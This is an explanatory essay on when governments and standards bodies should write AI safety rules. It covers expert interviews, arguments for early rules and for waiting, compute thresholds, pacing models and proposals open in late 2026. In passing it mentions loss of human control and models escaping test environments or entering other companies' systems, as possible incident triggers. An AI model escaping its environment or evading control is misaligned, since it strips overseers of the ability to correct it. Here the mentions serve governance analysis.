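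## Interviews and arguments about when to write AI safety rules

Nobody can yet judge AI rules by their results, so the debate about when to write them relies heavily on general arguments and on the experience of people who draft standards. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards to find out what formal bodies such as ISO and IEC could usefully do about the most advanced models.

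### Fifty interviews

Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees who differed as much as possible, an approach called maximum variation sampling. Some drafted standards in formal bodies, some worked for competitors of those bodies, such as industry consortia, and others used standards in companies or governments. Drafters alone would have been a poor sample because they have an interest in more drafting. One interviewee said that some drafters see every problem as one for ISO to solve.

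The study focused on harmful bias in large language models. Researchers had studied bias in older AI systems for years, and those systems are fairly easy to check because they sort people into groups. Under the American four-fifths rule, an employer that shortlists 50 per cent of men but only 35 per cent of women may be discriminating, because the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, below the rule's threshold of 80 per cent. A chatbot that writes text for many purposes has no single rate to compare. Laws also differ between countries, and one interviewee said that a system following the four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in Britain.

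Roberts and Ziosi found four problems. Few companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Consortia and government institutes publish similar documents more quickly, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. They also doubted that a certificate for a model would keep its value for long, because companies change their models often.

Disagreements about values were another difficulty. Standards bodies expect members to argue on technical grounds, which works badly when they disagree about what counts as fair. One ISO/IEC report deals with this by treating bias as a kind of accuracy problem and leaving fairness aside.

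Forty-five countries took an active part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI and 25 more observed, but civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries struggled to afford the work. One interviewee thought a newcomer needed more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures, which is as long as the shortest ISO projects take. Another said that well-paid company experts spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Large companies can also place experts in several national delegations, each of which has a vote. Some of the most important AI developers, including OpenAI, had largely stayed away.

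The last problem was speed. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months, and by the time the committees had dealt with bias in systems that sort people, companies were selling language models. Some interviewees said attempts to include more people had slowed the work further, because members who attended irregularly reopened questions the committees had nearly settled.

Roberts and Ziosi considered letting newer organisations replace the formal bodies, as the IETF did for the internet. They rejected this because internet companies needed common protocols, while AI companies have weaker incentives to write strict safety standards. Hurrying the formal bodies would weaken their scrutiny and still leave them slower than the newer organisations. They proposed that formal bodies handle "trailing-edge" subjects, such as how a company should organise its risk management, and that safety institutes and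 consortia write "leading-edge" specifications, such as how to run a particular test.

The division is sensible, but it may put the most important decisions in the lower tier. If a formal standard requires a company to test its models by suitable methods, and a consortium of AI companies chooses the methods, the consortium decides how strict the standard is. Government safety institutes would be more independent, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with ISO and IEC appeared weak.

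### How much the interviews can establish

Interviews are good evidence about how a procedure works in practice, especially where few records exist. Roberts and Ziosi point out that many standards bodies publish little about who proposed a standard or took part in drafting it. Someone who attended the meetings can say, for example, whether newcomers reopened an old question.

The same person cannot say how often this happens elsewhere, or how good the standard would have been without the newcomers. The paper mostly attributes views to "some" or "multiple" interviewees, but exact counts would not have helped much, because the researchers chose the 50 interviewees for variety. If 30 of them had complained about delay, it would not follow that 60 per cent of all standards experts would. The researchers also warn that the fairness case is not designed to represent every area of AI.

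The people quoted may also benefit from making a rival organisation look bad, whether they are consortium staff who call ISO slow or committee members who call a consortium unaccountable. A criticism is more believable when it embarrasses the speaker's own organisation, but the paper identifies the people it quotes only by number, so readers usually cannot check whether it does.

### The case for early rules

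In an essay written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argued that people worried about AI safety should start building the capacity to write standards. Regulators often adopt whatever standards already exist, and setting up a new standards body would take several years. If researchers waited until they had found reliable safety methods, nobody might be ready to turn those methods into rules.

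A commenter who had written an earlier report on AI standards replied that standards seldom influence the leading developers and usually spread the leaders' practices to everyone else. This is a good objection to relying on voluntary standards for frontier AI, but a law can bind the leaders too. In any case, O'Keefe and colleagues mainly argue for preparing the organisations early, which does not require anyone to settle the technical details before understanding them.

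In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) make the stronger claim that the case for firm intervention may weaken over time, even though regulators know more later. They compare this to a pandemic. If infections double every week, a lockdown that could have stopped the spread at 100 cases would have to contain 1,600 if it began four weeks later. AI systems might cause similarly rapid harm if many services depend on the same faulty model.

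The pandemic comparison works best once something harmful has started to spread and the authorities have a measure that can stop it. Before that, a rule may address the wrong danger. Kolt and colleagues accept that nobody can predict AI's capabilities reliably, so they want early action and rules that change as evidence arrives.

Politicians often cite past inaction to argue for new rules. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026), who sponsors one of the AI bills discussed below, says that Congress failed on social media by letting technology companies regulate themselves. The example shows that waiting can become permanent, but not that an early law would have been a good one.

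Britain's AI Security Institute gave a more technical reason for urgency in a letter to the prime minister dated 29 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that the institute said there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. It also said that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems, and that companies were already using AI to develop new models. If more capable systems arrive before the techniques improve, rules written afterwards may come too late to prevent a loss of control.

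Opponents of early rules can cite the same letter. If nobody knows a method that works, a legislature cannot require one. It could still restrict development until someone finds one, but that would be much more burdensome.

### The case for waiting

The most practical reason to wait is that tests of AI models are immature. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that small changes to a question's wording can significantly alter a model's score, and that testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. A high score can also be hard to interpret, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an untrained person make a weapon.

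A poor test can do harm if people trust it. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous and each of the 10 would cause one accident, but general safeguards on all 100 models prevent half of the accidents, leaving five. A regulator then introduces a test, bans the models it catches and lets the others drop their safeguards. If the test catches seven dangerous models, three accidents remain. If it catches only four, six remain, which is one more than before the test.

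The best reply is to keep the safeguards on the models that the test clears. Even with the poor test, which catches four, only three accidents then remain, because the safeguards prevent half of the other six. An early test can therefore be useful alongside other precautions even when it would be dangerous to replace them with it.

In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) worries more about losing AI's benefits. Yoo wants flexible standards that vary between industries and are based on comparing AI's risks with what would happen without it. On that view, a diagnostic program that errs in 5 per cent of cases may be worth allowing if doctors err in 10 per cent. Yoo cites Australia's Productivity Commission, an official advisory body, which argued in 2024 that pre-emptive rules would be either ineffective, because the harms were unknown, or too restrictive. In 2025 it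 added that untested guardrails were more likely to raise uncertainty than lower it. The Australian government has since said it will not proceed for now with the mandatory guardrails it had proposed.

Checking results afterwards works well for harms that are common and repairable. For example, a hospital can count an AI program's wrong diagnoses, compare them with its doctors' record and change the program. This approach is much less suited to rare catastrophes, because years without one would be weak evidence of safety and the first might be irreversible. The Commission's argument is therefore more persuasive for ordinary uses of AI than for the most capable models.

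Early rules may also suit established companies. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in the critical commentary *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than an existing bill and could forestall stronger rules later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake.

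Hashim disagrees with those who want to wait. The commentary objects to a weak early law because it might use up Congress's willingness to pass a strong one. Waiting would not remove the companies' influence either, and they may have more money and customers by then. Lawmakers can limit the danger by setting minimum duties and letting states or later regulators go further.

### Rules that start or change on a condition

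Several proposals avoid setting a single date for all the rules. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty whose duties begin when a developer trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would then examine the model and the company's security and management. An international network of safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

Compute is a convenient trigger for regulation because training a large model takes many specialised chips, which few companies make. But the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulation at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a 10,000-fold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ for its strictest model rules.

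Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 10²⁴ after two years, so it would fall well below the threshold but be just as dangerous. Some researchers therefore want the threshold reviewed every year, and others every couple of months. The large ozone and ship safety treaties could not have changed at that pace through their ordinary procedures, so governments would probably have to let a technical committee update the threshold.

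A trigger based on measured abilities would track the danger more closely, but the tests are still weak, and someone has to bear the burden of proof until they improve. One researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues wants tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts. Others want developers to show that their models are safe. A poor test would let many dangerous models through under the first approach and hold back many safe ones under the second.

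Another middle course is to regulate procedures before setting numerical limits. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) summarises a NIST plan that sorts subjects by how ready they are for standardisation. Those that are ready include terminology, shared testing practices, and incident response plans. Ways of explaining a model's decisions need more basic research.

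Procedural rules can start early because they remain useful when the technology changes. A duty to report a serious incident does not depend on how the model works. But a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, particularly if it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it does under the EU's code of practice. Procedural rules should therefore produce the information needed to set limits later, for example by requiring companies to record their test results in the same format.

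Expiry dates can help too, but their effect depends on which provision expires. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The states would then regain their powers unless Congress acted again. If a safety duty had an expiry date, the protection would lapse unless Congress renewed it, so companies that disliked the duty would only have to block the renewal.

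A review date is less risky but also less forceful. Kolt and colleagues compared four AI frameworks that allow for change and found that none specifies what evidence should prompt a change. One of them, a 2023 US executive order, was easy to change, and the next president revoked it in January 2025. Drafters could guard against arbitrary changes by naming the evidence in advance, such as a set number of incidents that the existing rule should have prevented.

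### Where the history stops being a good guide

The earlier cases differ from AI safety in ways that affect timing, most basically in enforcement. Modem makers adopted V.90 because their customers wanted it, but an AI developer that adopts a costly safeguard may fall behind its competitors. Drafting a safety standard two years sooner therefore brings little benefit if nobody will enforce it until later.

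AI can be easier or harder to correct than most older technologies, depending on how it is released. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard for every user within days. By contrast, ships built under a flawed rule may sail for decades, and the first Wi-Fi cards could not run the best replacement for their broken security. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the copies or make their owners install a correction.

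The case for starting early is therefore stronger for rules about publishing model weights than for rules about models that stay on a company's computers. If a rule comes too late, weights that have already been published cannot be recalled. If a hasty rule wrongly blocks publication, it can usually be corrected and the developer can publish later, though researchers and small companies must do without the weights in the meantime. Being able to update a hosted model is only a partial protection, because the model can also do permanent damage before anyone corrects it.

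AI also differs in its pace of change. The compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, it grows eightfold during an 18-month ISO project and 64-fold during a 36-month one. GSM's drafters could spend eight years on a mobile telephone system because people would still want to make calls when it was finished. A detailed AI test might be obsolete by the day it is published, but a rule about who must report an accident probably would not be.

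Many writers prefer to compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison and sets out the main objections to it. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also harder to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree more about its dangers.

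Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because failures also offer lessons. After 1945 governments seriously discussed giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work, an idea that would normally have seemed extreme. These discussions culminated in the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected. One of the works attributes the plan's failure to growing hostility between the two countries, along with secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. Another argues that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

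This suggests that a new technology can open a brief period in which governments will consider ambitious proposals. Negotiators with a text already prepared could take advantage of it, as they did after Chernobyl with guidelines written before the accident. But preparation could not have saved the Baruch Plan if the Soviet government objected to its substance. One author in the review argues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Waiting for a similar balance before agreeing on AI rules would mean accepting the danger first.

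The review also describes an argument against leaving safety research until just before the most powerful systems arrive. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs despite strict secrecy at Los Alamos. If AI secrets leaked as quickly, a leading company would have only a short time to pause for safety work before its rivals caught up.

### What models of pacing add

Economists have begun to calculate what such a pause could achieve. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, and to delay no advance by more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival does not take the lead.

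The calculation starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months at full speed. Without further safety research, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so the research would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times. If a laboratory spent all its compute on safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months.

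Under the scenario's assumptions, both promises look possible, because the regulator can allow 30 months in total, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the halvings alone would take about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a government that announced both a strict limit and a short delay could be promising something impossible.

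Gan also asks when a laboratory should do the extra safety work. Later research may be more productive because researchers have better models to study, but a late pause cannot undo risks the laboratory has already taken. One feasible plan is to start with safety research and then follow the original development path. Because compute keeps growing in the meantime, a laboratory that starts that path 12 months late can keep to the original pace with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety.

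In the most cautious version of this plan, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers would receive nothing for the first two years and lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as the scenario assumes, a pause of seven and a half months would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent of that value. Measuring the productivity of safety research could therefore avoid much unnecessary delay, and the measurement can begin before governments agree on any limit.

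The paper also describes what inspectors would have to check. They would need to see what a company's chips are doing to enforce a rule on how it divides its compute, while a ceiling on risk would require outside assessors to estimate the probability of catastrophe. A compute rule is easier to introduce early, but it leaves the risk uncertain because nobody knows how much protection the safety research will provide.

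A second model implies that such a rule would need to cover the whole industry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. When they race, they complete development in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the same development would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. When only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost.

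This gives a reason to doubt that voluntary promises can substitute for rules while committees draft them. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and leaves companies free to develop as fast as they like. Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow development, because the reward for getting ahead is unchanged. The audits could still reduce risk in other ways.

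The two papers are hard to reconcile because the 69 months under the common rule far exceed the 30 that the first model allows before a foreign rival catches up. A slowdown on that scale would probably need the rival's agreement, so a national rule could achieve only part of it.

These numbers are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from the forecasters' judgement, and the second model also depends on an assumption about how much compute racing companies devote to research. The models are most useful for showing which facts matter. They suggest that starting later leaves fewer options, but that starting early with the wrong kind of limit could have serious downsides.

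### Proposals open in December 2026

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office describes four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and AI does what they want.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
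- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves beneficial purposes, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Seeking international agreement first may avoid conflicting national rules, but it also lets the slowest government delay protection in Britain.

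The reporting and checking guardrails could be ready soonest, since several laws and company frameworks already contain similar duties. The first guardrail is much harder to turn into a rule. The institute that will draft the standards has just said that no known method can make a model consistently do what its developers intend. Governments can adopt the first guardrail as an aim, like the principles in the 1967 space treaty, but companies could not yet prove that they had met it.

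Under the nuclear accident treaty, the duty to report depends on officials judging whether contamination may cross a border. A rule for reporting AI incidents would be safer if it instead named events that a company can recognise at once, such as a model leaving its test environment or entering another company's systems. Asking companies to decide whether an incident is "significant" would risk delays like the one after Chernobyl.

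*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government testers inside companies and let the government limit how quickly a company's AI capabilities grow.

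The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this a very long time given the pace of AI. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts within that time. Yet 18 months may be too short to write good standards. Europe's committee needed 41 months to publish its first standard, and lawmakers postponed the duties that relied on the others.

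The drafters could reduce this problem by giving each part its own start date. Large developers could begin reporting incidents and publishing safety frameworks within weeks, because California already requires them to do both. Testers could also enter the companies early to try out their methods before a model's release depends on the results. Governments similarly practised chemical weapons inspections at their own plants before the treaty was finished. Only the pass-or-fail standards would need the full 18 months or longer.

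The bill's sponsors seem to accept part of this reasoning. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs says the bill sets a floor for the states and can adapt as the technology changes, while Don Beyer wants Congress to act swiftly and "get it right". The emergency power is the hardest part to judge. It is quick because it needs no finished test, but without clear criteria an official could use it too freely or hesitate until the harm was done.

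The table sets out how ready the main elements of these proposals are, judging by the closest past case.

| Element | Proposed in | Closest past case | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Manchester Compact, SAFE AI Act | Nuclear accident notification, agreed in months | A list of recognisable events |
| Published safety frameworks | SAFE AI Act | California's law, already in force | Very little |
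| Independent checks | Manchester Compact, all three bills | Chemical weapons inspections, tried out before the treaty | Trial audits |
| Pass-or-fail safety standards | SAFE AI Act | Europe's harmonised standards, mostly unfinished | Tests that reliably predict harm |
| Limits on capability growth | SAFE AI Act | Limits on CFCs, which governments tightened in stages | Agreed measurements and some agreement with rivals |

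The comparison with CFCs makes the last proposal look more workable than it is. Governments could count tonnes of a chemical, and freezing its use was plainly a step in the right direction. AI capability has no similar unit. Regulators could measure compute more easily, and could start with a loose limit and tighten it, but as algorithms improved, the same limit would allow more capable systems.

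The United States and China are also holding talks on AI, but agreement on limits seems furthest away there. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that the two countries start with procedures that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents, and predicts that their work together will be slower than work among like-minded governments. Hatz reviews studies of nuclear safety cooperation that support a modest start. Sharing complex safety technology required a great deal of trust because it can reveal secrets, whereas simpler advice was easier to share.

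A limit on speed would be worth more, because each government fears that the other will overtake it. It would also need verification. AI negotiators have an advantage over those who discussed biological weapons inspections, because large collections of chips are easier to find than a bacterial culture. However, inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing without learning the owner's secrets. The two governments could test ways of doing this at a few data centres before agreeing on any limit, because a failed trial would do them much less harm than a failed treaty.
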